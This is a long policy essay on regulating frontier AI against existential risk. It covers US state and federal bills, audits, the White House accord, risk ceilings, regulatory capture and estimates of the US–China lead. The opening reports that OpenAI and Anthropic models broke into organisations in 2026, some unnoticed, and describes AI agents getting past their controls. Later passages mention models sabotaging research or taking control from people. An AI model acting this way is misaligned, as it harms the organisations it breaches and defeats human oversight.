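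For existential risk, near misses are the most useful incidents to report, because nobody would be left to report an extinction. When an AI agent gets past its controls but does little damage, the incident shows which controls failed. Officials cannot rely on victims to report these incidents. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into in 2026 never noticed the break-ins.

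### Outside audits

The federal draft would go further than SB 53 by requiring large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months. The auditor would have full access to the company's records, staff and systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would certify the auditors and receive $300 million over three years. CAISI is a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with their developers. The draft's safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill places different duties on developers of different sizes.

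Under the draft, auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety plan. A company with a poor plan could therefore pass by following it. But an auditor can still find out whether the company ran the tests it described and fixed the problems it found, which an outsider cannot learn from the published plan.

Companies would also choose and pay their own auditors. Utah legislators are looking for a way to prevent this conflict of interest without expanding the state government, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). At the same panel discussion, Matt Schruers, head of a technology industry association, said legislators have to define what an AI audit measures before anyone can pass or fail one. He suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

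As introduced, two California bills from 2025 set different rules for who could audit AI. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could use the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury. That defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but by weakening liability it would also reduce their incentive to prevent harms that the certifier had overlooked.

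Another option is for government staff to assess the labs. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a national system centred on CAISI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of that plan, points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Two audits per lab each year would mean about ten in total. The review also warns that mandatory assessment will only restrain companies if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It describes liability for severe harm as the hardest part to settle, because OpenAI's plan gives a principle but no workable legal standard.

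### The dispute over federal and state law

Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law. Its supporters want one national standard, and its opponents fear that Congress will remove state protections without replacing them with anything as strong. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to preempt state laws, through that year's defence bill, also failed.

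President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" rules. Governors and legislators from both parties opposed the order, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that several of the steps the order called for had stalled by May 2026. The White House published a legislative framework in March, but its recommendations do not override any state law.

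Political pressure may have achieved more than the order itself. A bill on safety plans and incident reports, proposed by Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, passed a state House committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House sent the leader of the state Senate a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

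There are reasonable arguments for and against letting states regulate AI. Schruers argues that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a law on model development passed in California or New York could effectively govern the whole country. For reducing existential risk, however, that reach is an advantage if the law is good. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because, he says, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Three years is also twice as long as the 18-month takeoff in Gan's main case.

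Trump argues that a patchwork of state rules would let China catch up, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). Abiri replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained by giving up safety rules would not last. But someone who thinks the United States has no time to spare could find the same figures worrying.

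The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the president's order. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those areas don't include direct limits on risk or speed, so courts might have to decide whether a state could still impose one.

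Such a bill's effect on existential risk depends on what it replaces. California's law does not require audits, so replacing it with a federal law that does could be an improvement. But the draft's audit and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. And if states were about to pass stronger laws, the federal law could leave developers with fewer restraints than they would otherwise have faced.

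Since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

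A bill could therefore pass the House and still fail. Democrats hold at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. None of the three speakers at the December event that Keith covered expected a comprehensive law within a year. As of December 2026, the state laws remain in place, and no federal statute overrides them.

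### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The larger initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29.

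The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and prevent it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
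- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

A company that ignores the accord faces no penalty, and companies do not have to publish what their auditors find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories also have no common auditor or testing method, although they plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. The text says legislators may later turn the four layers into law, but even then each company could develop AI as fast as it liked.

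Gan used his model of racing labs to estimate what the accord could achieve. He had no data on how the audits would work, so he modeled every lab putting more of its compute into safety research. In the model, half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Raising that share from 5% to 25% therefore makes safety learning about 62% faster.

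| Safety share at every lab | Capability research when labs race | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety compute lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, while a common rule with the same safety share lowers it by 71. The gap exists partly because racing labs respond to the extra safety by speeding up. They also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% gain in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

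The real response might be weaker. When the safety share is 25%, Gan's labs put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers, because the model gives them no income from customers during the takeoff. Actual companies need that income. Gan also leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a dangerous AI model and persuades the board to withdraw it. On the other hand, even the 21-point reduction depends on the signatories raising their safety shares, which the accord does not require.

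### A legal ceiling on risk

The European Union has stronger powers than any American regulator. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses a "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing such a risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to restrict the model or take it off the European market.

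EU law doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, but they write their own criteria for that judgement. The Commission's powers apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a system that a developer uses only internally.

A stricter version would put the number into law and require each developer to make a safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below that number. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes such a ceiling as the last and most demanding of four options. The group wrote the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

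The first option is a temporary pause, during which a company would have to use all its compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training new models. The government could impose this quickly, but companies might prepare training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

In the second option, at least 70% of compute would serve customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving no more than 5% for capability research. Auditors can't easily distinguish safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would fund the work alone, and its competitors would benefit too. But if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best methods out of safety experiments,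 which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the publication rules work.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the second option's effect. If a rule limits every lab's capability research to 5% of compute, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 40%, even with only 5% used for safety. With a 10% limit, it is 52%. The higher limit may be more realistic, because the AI Futures Project assumes that safety research will also produce capability gains equivalent to another 5% of compute.

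The third option would make companies wait for some period, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would slow development most if progress were very fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. It would also delay the arrival of models capable enough to sabotage research or shape their successors to share their goals.

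Under the fourth option, the ceiling on risk, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a coming period, and the government would combine the estimates into a weighted average. A company over the limit would have to slow down, withdraw a model or add safeguards. The assessors have to look ahead because the regulator cannot wait for an irreversible failure before acting.

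Unlike a fixed compute share, the ceiling would let a company reduce its risk in the cheapest way available, such as choosing a less efficient design that people can understand or paying for closer monitoring of its agents. It would also slow companies most near the end of the takeoff, when their systems are most dangerous, whereas a fixed share adds most of its delay early on.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the ceiling with numbers offered only "for the sake of example", including the 18-month takeoff and 75% risk that Gan borrowed. In this example, the ceiling lowers the chance that AI permanently takes control from people to about 40%, while the United States stays ahead of China. That 40% allows each of three companies a risk of roughly 1% a month.

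These figures are the group's judgements, and it says it is highly uncertain about the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of the safety problem. Gan's results cannot confirm the 40% either, because he chose the rate at which safety research reduces danger so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to that level.

A monthly limit on risk also doesn't cap the total. Three companies that each create a 1% risk of catastrophe every month have a combined 42% chance of causing one over 18 months, close to the group's figure. If the rule stretched the takeoff to 30 months and the monthly limit stayed the same, the total would be about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower each company's limit to less than 0.6% a month.

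Even the lower limit, a 1% risk per month, would be very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% limit allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. The group doubts that companies could easily meet even this limit during a fast takeoff, when a training run might produce a much more capable system than its developer expected.

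The ceiling would depend on reliable risk estimates. METR, which helped review OpenAI's defences, already writes risk reports with the cooperation of several companies, but the one the AI Futures Project cites contains no numerical estimate of the risk. Companies would press assessors for favourable numbers, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. An assessor's bias would be hard to prove, while a compute limit is the same for everyone and easier to check. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with the simpler options and testing the auditing arrangements before the most dangerous systems arrive. A badly run ceiling could take the place of cruder rules that companies would find harder to manipulate.

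## Rules that misdirect safety work or protect large firms

A law meant to reduce existential risk can increase it in the country that adopts it. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 LessWrong post, illustrates this with short fictional scenes. The author doesn't expect every scene to come true, and some are deliberately incompatible, but would expect more than one of the patterns behind them to appear if Congress passed heavy regulation.

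### Safety staff working on the wrong problem

In one scene, Alice works on a company's safety team and suspects that its new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests miss. The agency won't approve the model because it recognises some faces, such as those with tattoos or heavy piercings, slightly less well than the previous version did. Her manager agrees that this hardly matters. But the company can't release the model without approval, and Alice has spent two months investigating her suspicion without finding anything, so he tells her to work on face recognition or lose her job.

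Legally required work crowds out more important work because only a legal requirement can stop a release. This increases existential risk if legislators name specific problems that turn out to be minor and the same few people must do both kinds of work.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly avoid naming specific problems, because each company writes its own safety plan. If legislators add detailed requirements to prevent vague plans, the law becomes more likely to go out of date.

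The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on frontier safety, would instead have an outside verifier judge whether a very large developer's measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. That verifier would have a reason to listen to someone like Alice. However, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post from August 2026, points out that the bill dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft, so federal law would do less to protect her job if she spoke up.

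The complaint about irrelevant requirements fits the European Union's AI Act better. Much of the Act sorts uses of AI, such as biometric identification, by risk, and CSIS argued in 2023 that this would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The final version added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, so the objection now applies only to the rest of the Act.

The direct demands on staff time look modest. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, used several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the work it would create for a frontier developer. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The highest figure is about one and a half full-time jobs. Anthropic, by comparison, moved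 more than a hundred employees to safety and security work during its delay in 2026.

These are guesses by language models about a bill that legislators later changed. They also don't show whose time the work would take. If only three people in a company can test a model for a particular danger, losing one of them for half a year matters more than the total suggests.

Companies may also put effort into escaping a rule. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another post from 2023, predicts that developers will avoid a costly new approval by presenting dangerous new models as small updates, as Boeing did by presenting the 737 MAX as a version of an older aircraft. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. SB 53 closes the simplest form of this loophole because developers must report on "substantially modified" models as well as new ones, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.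 Developers can still argue about what counts as substantial.

The European Union faces a similar problem. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high compliance costs encourage companies to get around the AI Act, while fines of up to 7% of global revenue encourage them to obey its exact wording. Companies may therefore pay lawyers to find ways around the Act that still comply with its wording.

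The LessWrong post compares AI regulation to institutional review boards, the university committees on which Yampolskiy and Fox modelled their proposal for AI research. The post gives no example, but a well-known case supports the comparison. In 2007 a US agency halted a study of a medical checklist because the researchers had not obtained consent from each patient. The checklist, which included steps as simple as washing hands, had greatly reduced infections in Michigan's intensive care units. Rules written to protect people from risky experiments had stopped work that made them safer. The agency changed its position within months. The case shows a risk of requiring approval before work begins, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't do.

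### Applicants that regulators already know

In another scene, a small team wants computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. The agency refuses again, while it approves large requests from leading AI companies and from defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Officials regard those companies as national assets and have dealt with them for years, and the application form suits their requests. This can happen without anyone at the agency wanting it, because staff follow procedures that came out of a political compromise and don't accommodate the small team.

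The post's evidence is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. As officials apply it, the Act has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable energy projects. Congress created some of these exemptions, for oil and gas wells, in 2005. A law that environmentalists had campaigned for thus came to slow some projects that would reduce emissions, while an established industry gained exemptions.

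For AI, the danger depends on whether researchers need permission to use computing power. No frontier law now in force requires such permission, and small teams fall well below those laws' thresholds. Governments can also favour small teams, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute did by giving grants for research on keeping AI under control.

The FRONTIER Act could create the same problem among outside verifiers, because a government official would license them. METR and Redwood Research, which found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in 2026, are small but know a great deal about AI. A large accounting firm would find it easier than they would to fill in the forms and prove that it met formal requirements on insurance or staffing. If the licensing rules emphasised such requirements, companies might end up with auditors who were good at paperwork but poor at finding dangerous behaviour.

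### What compliance costs and who pays

In the scene about market power, Congress has banned anyone without a licence from training models above a compute limit. Darren can no longer work on open-source AI. Everyone has to buy access from a few large companies, whose profits double. Outside researchers can also no longer examine powerful models directly, which some had done to make the models easier to control.

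In *Rules for Robots* (2023), James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that large established firms benefit when governments add rules without repealing old ones, because those firms can best absorb the cost. He considers licences especially harmful because new competitors need permission before they can start. He says occupational licensing has reduced competition, often with little or no improvement in quality.

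The size of this barrier depends on the cost of compliance. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) compared official estimates for several rules with estimates from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The table adds his later figures for New York.

| Rule | Companies covered | Official estimate per company, first year | Language models' estimate per company, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
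| Proposed federal reporting rule for frontier developers | 0–15 | 333 hours, if 15 companies share the total | 280–1,140 hours |
| RAISE Act, as of June 2025 | Frontier developers | None given | 1,070–2,810 hours |
| California privacy rules, risk assessments | 13,082–52,326 | 120 hours | 90–580 hours |
| California privacy rules, automated decisions | 13,082–52,326 | 240–360 hours | 80–730 hours |

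None of these numbers is reliable. Industry groups told the government that the official figure for the federal reporting rule was too low. Rinehart cites a review by Congress's auditors in which one official estimate for a different rule was off by as much as $270 million. The language models' estimates for the federal rule differed by a factor of four.

Even so, paperwork is a small part of what a frontier developer spends, and a start-up that can afford to train a frontier model can afford the paperwork too. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists used for lawyers, 2,810 hours cost about $283,000. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites an estimate of around $130 million for developing Gemini Ultra, an older Google model. The paperwork would have added about 0.2% to that. The head of a crypto payments company guessed that the federal rule would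 cost $815,500 a year, the highest outside guess that Rinehart quotes, and that would have added 0.6%.

Differences between state laws add less work for companies than one might expect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's law, but a company that meets New York's deadline can usually meet California's with much of the same work.

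Opponents of regulation often quote a much higher figure, that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces this estimate to 2021 work by Laurer and colleagues. The EU added duties for general-purpose models after that, before passing the Act in 2024, so the estimate doesn't include the cost of those duties. It is more relevant to a small company that sells software for a regulated use, such as choosing job applicants. Abiri disputes the claim that compliance costs put start-ups out of business, but in 2025 the European Commission asked how it could reduce the burden on smaller companies.

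The largest total costs come from rules that have little to do with existential risk. California's automated-decision rule covers so many businesses that the state's economists put its first-year cost at $835 million. A broader California bill, AB 1018, would have regulated software that makes important decisions about people. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), Rinehart reports language-model estimates that the bill would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years, and notes that a state agency warned it could cover Excel workbooks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that rules on how businesses use AI can add paperwork throughout the economy without settling what responsible use is.

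Such rules may be worthwhile for other reasons, for instance if they prevent unfair decisions about jobs or loans. But they are evidence that the point about Alice also applies to legislators and officials, who have limited time and can spend it on problems unrelated to catastrophe.

### Exempting small developers

Broughel himself suggests thresholds for small businesses, and legislators have adopted the idea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to match duties to a company's risk and resources. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found that fewer than ten developers worldwide had models trained with more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a lower limit than California's. New York first based its threshold on the cost of training compute. According to Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), legislators agreed to replace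 this with annual revenue of $500 million, the figure California uses for its strictest duties.

A threshold weakens the argument about entry barriers, but it can exempt dangerous developers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that compute thresholds could catch harmless systems and miss smaller models that do real damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. A revenue threshold could miss a company that trains a very powerful model before it earns any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars from investors before it sold any product.

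If a rule does keep out competitors, fewer people would control the technology, and existential risk could rise or fall. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two lowers the danger if the winner's prize remains half of the industry's value. If having fewer labs also made the contest winner-takes-all, each of the two would wait another month only if it cut the hazard by at least 8%, almost the same as the 8.3% required with three labs. Market power slows the race if both companies keep their profits whoever wins, but speeds it up if the winner takes everything.

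### Which companies backed which bills

Regulatory capture happens when a rule or regulator is shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. People who suspect it often point out that leading AI companies ask for regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for an exemption from competition law, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He accused AI companies of wanting barriers to entry and called this "moat digging".

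Most of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Their opposition is evidence against the view that frontier safety laws are mainly a way to keep out competitors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that funds many start-ups, also opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53.

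Companies became more willing to support legislation as the alternative changed from no law to many state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology describes OpenAI's June 2026 plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and then stop states from passing their own. OpenAI also backs the Obernolte–Trahan framework and a Senate proposal, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, summed up the company's position as "Whatever we can get through".

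Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which leaked to the press in autumn 2026. It would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model that lacked adequate safeguards, including one of Anthropic's own. But it would override some state laws. After critics objected, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise that part to make the states' role clearer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this was still unacceptable, because the company had long demanded a very strong federal standard in return for overriding state laws and its own draft did not provide one.

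These cases suggest that companies try harder to keep the rules light than to shut out small rivals. Congressman Sam Liccardo told an audience in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits, Saxena reports. They may agree because the measures are sensible, or because the measures place little burden on developers. A direct limit on the speed of AI development would be a better test of the developers' support for regulation, because it would burden the leading companies most.

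Lobbying records show which topics a company lobbied on, but not whether it wanted stronger or weaker rules. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that from July to September, Nvidia spent $2.2 million, Anthropic $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million. Each amount was a company record, though Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. The reported topics include safety oversight for OpenAI and export controls for Anthropic and Nvidia.

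### What officials gain from preventing a rare disaster

A more general objection is that governments are unlikely to handle existential risk well. Tabarrok (2024) argues this in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, using public choice theory, which assumes that voters and officials pursue their own interests, as people in business do. A politician who prevents a disaster gets little credit, because voters never see what would have happened. Most of the benefit also goes to foreigners and people not yet born, who can't vote. Organised groups, however, notice at once when a law helps or hurts them.

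One reader replied that companies consider only the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok answered that owners have a reason to think ahead, because the price of an asset depends on its future income. A farmer about to retire, for example, won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the farm's sale price. The comparison works for losses the owner bears, but most of the losses in an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. Patience also doesn't stop a race, since in Gan's main case the contest for the prize does far more than impatience to make labs hurry.

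Recent politics gives the public-choice argument mixed support. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Politicians can therefore win votes by acting on AI, although the question also covered people worried about electricity bills or construction near their homes.

Self-interest inside Congress has been easier to see. Some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Obernolte and Trahan had already divided their draft into 11 bills, since a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor.

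### The example of nuclear power

Nuclear power shows that both weak and strict regulation can go wrong. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. Under the June draft, CAISI would certify AI auditors. It has a similar conflict of interest because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

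Stricter safety rules then contributed to longer construction times and higher costs for nuclear plants, although economists disagree about how much of the increase regulators caused. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity to prevent a similar disaster. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and estimated that the extra air pollution killed roughly 1,100 people a year. These deaths attracted far less attention than a nuclear accident does.

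Broughel gives a similar example from farming. European caution about genetically modified crops may have delayed golden rice, which prevents a dangerous vitamin deficiency, by up to ten years.

Both examples show that caution can lead to deaths, but not that it makes the disaster it is meant to prevent more likely. Germany's closures increased deaths because coal is more dangerous than nuclear power in normal use. If a rule holds back a new AI model, most customers will keep using an older one, which is usually less able to escape human control. People may die because a medical discovery comes later, which is a serious harm but not an existential risk. The rule increases existential risk only if it weakens safety research or gives an advantage to someone more dangerous than the developer it restrains.

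### Flawed rules compared with no rules

Broughel concludes that governments should normally rely on markets and on society's ability to recover from harm, an approach he calls resilience. He compares it with prevention in eight scenarios. Resilience does better in four, and neither approach is clearly better in the others. But in all four scenarios that favor resilience, either AI poses no serious danger or no policy can achieve the desired result, so prevention could not have done better. Broughel accepts that strict oversight can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. Many supporters of regulation believe the harm from advanced AI meets that description.

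Some readers who replied to *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* defended imperfect rules, arguing that a badly designed rule may still slow development and a captured regulator may still limit how many companies build advanced AI. One reader pointed to aviation, where flying remains extremely safe even though the 737 MAX exposed serious failures of oversight. However, aviation regulators have learned from decades of accidents, none of which threatened humanity's survival.

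Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, gave Tabarrok a similar reply. Kokotajlo agreed that regulation often fails but thought a world without it was in even greater danger. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that this reasoning appeals mainly to people who already expect a catastrophe. He wrote that someone who puts the risk at 10% might reasonably fear that strong regulation would create a dictatorship or hand safety work to less competent people.

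People can disagree about whether a rule reduces total risk because they start with different estimates of the risk from loss of control. If a hypothetical rule removes a quarter of that risk but adds five percentage points of risk from a permanent dictatorship, the total falls to 65% for someone who starts at 80% and rises to 12.5% for someone who starts at 10%.

Kokotajlo told Ngo that capture was the most likely outcome of regulation, and he left OpenAI partly because he expected the rules under discussion to spare the large companies that most needed to stop. He still wanted developers, at a minimum, to tell the public what their internal systems could do and why they believed those systems were safe, so that no company could develop advanced AI in secret. He also favored a pause because companies would find it harder to capture than a more complicated rule, though he doubted it would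 happen.

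## Rules that delay development or move it abroad

A pause may be harder to capture than a complicated rule, but a pause in one country does not stop developers elsewhere. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* also imagines this problem. In its scenario, a disaster film frightens the American public, and Congress bans nearly all advanced AI work. Some researchers emigrate to India and Australia, while developers in India and China keep going. Within one to four years the world faces the same danger as before, but the work now happens in countries that care less about safety. American researchers have meanwhile studied weak systems, and almost nothing they learned applies to the strong ones.

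The scene combines two objections to slowing AI in one country: that development will move to places the rule doesn't reach (displacement), and that the delay will produce little useful safety work.

### How large the lead is

Suppose a country leads a rival by L months, and a rule delays the country's developers by d months while the rival continues at its old pace. The remaining lead is L − d months, so the country stays ahead only if d is less than L. A partial slowdown counts in proportion, so working at half speed for six months delays development by three months.

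Estimates of L vary with what the testers measure. In April 2026 the US government's CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), two of them not public, in five fields. V4 did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. But DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

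Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was on average four months behind the best closed model between January and late May 2026. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it is plausibly as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. If its score has to be strictly higher, the gap is six months.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch also found an average gap of eight points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The gap may be larger still because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor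 of two, although faults at the companies that host open models may lower their scores on private tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short cyberattack tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. The institute tested only cyberattack abilities and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

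| What the testers compared | Lead | After a 3-month delay | After a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, plausible ties count as catching up | 4 months | 1 month ahead | 8 months behind |
| Open and closed models, ties don't count | 6 months | 3 months ahead | 6 months behind |
| Open and closed models, short cyber tasks | 4 months | 1 month ahead | 8 months behind |
| Open and closed models, long cyberattacks | 7 months | 4 months ahead | 5 months behind |
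| American and Chinese models, five fields | 8 months | 5 months ahead | 4 months behind |

A three-month delay would leave only a month of the lead on the lowest estimates, and more on the others. A twelve-month delay is longer than any estimate of the lead. The voluntary pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted a few weeks each, so they put little of the lead at risk.

None of these tests covered Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed, because Kimi had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking of text models. A joint British and American test later found Kimi well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI said it was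 less certain than usual about Kimi's cyber ability because its estimate came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that AI now progresses more in a month than it used to.

### What the simple subtraction leaves out

Four of the table's five rows compare open with closed models rather than China with the United States. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models but keep some of their best models closed, so the American lead over China could be shorter than the gap in those rows. Unreleased American models could make it longer.

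All five leads also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability, which a government planning a delay needs to know. Suppose the follower is eight points behind on some scale, the leader took eight months to gain those points, and the follower now gains two points a month. The measured lead is eight months, but the follower will reach the leader's present level in four.

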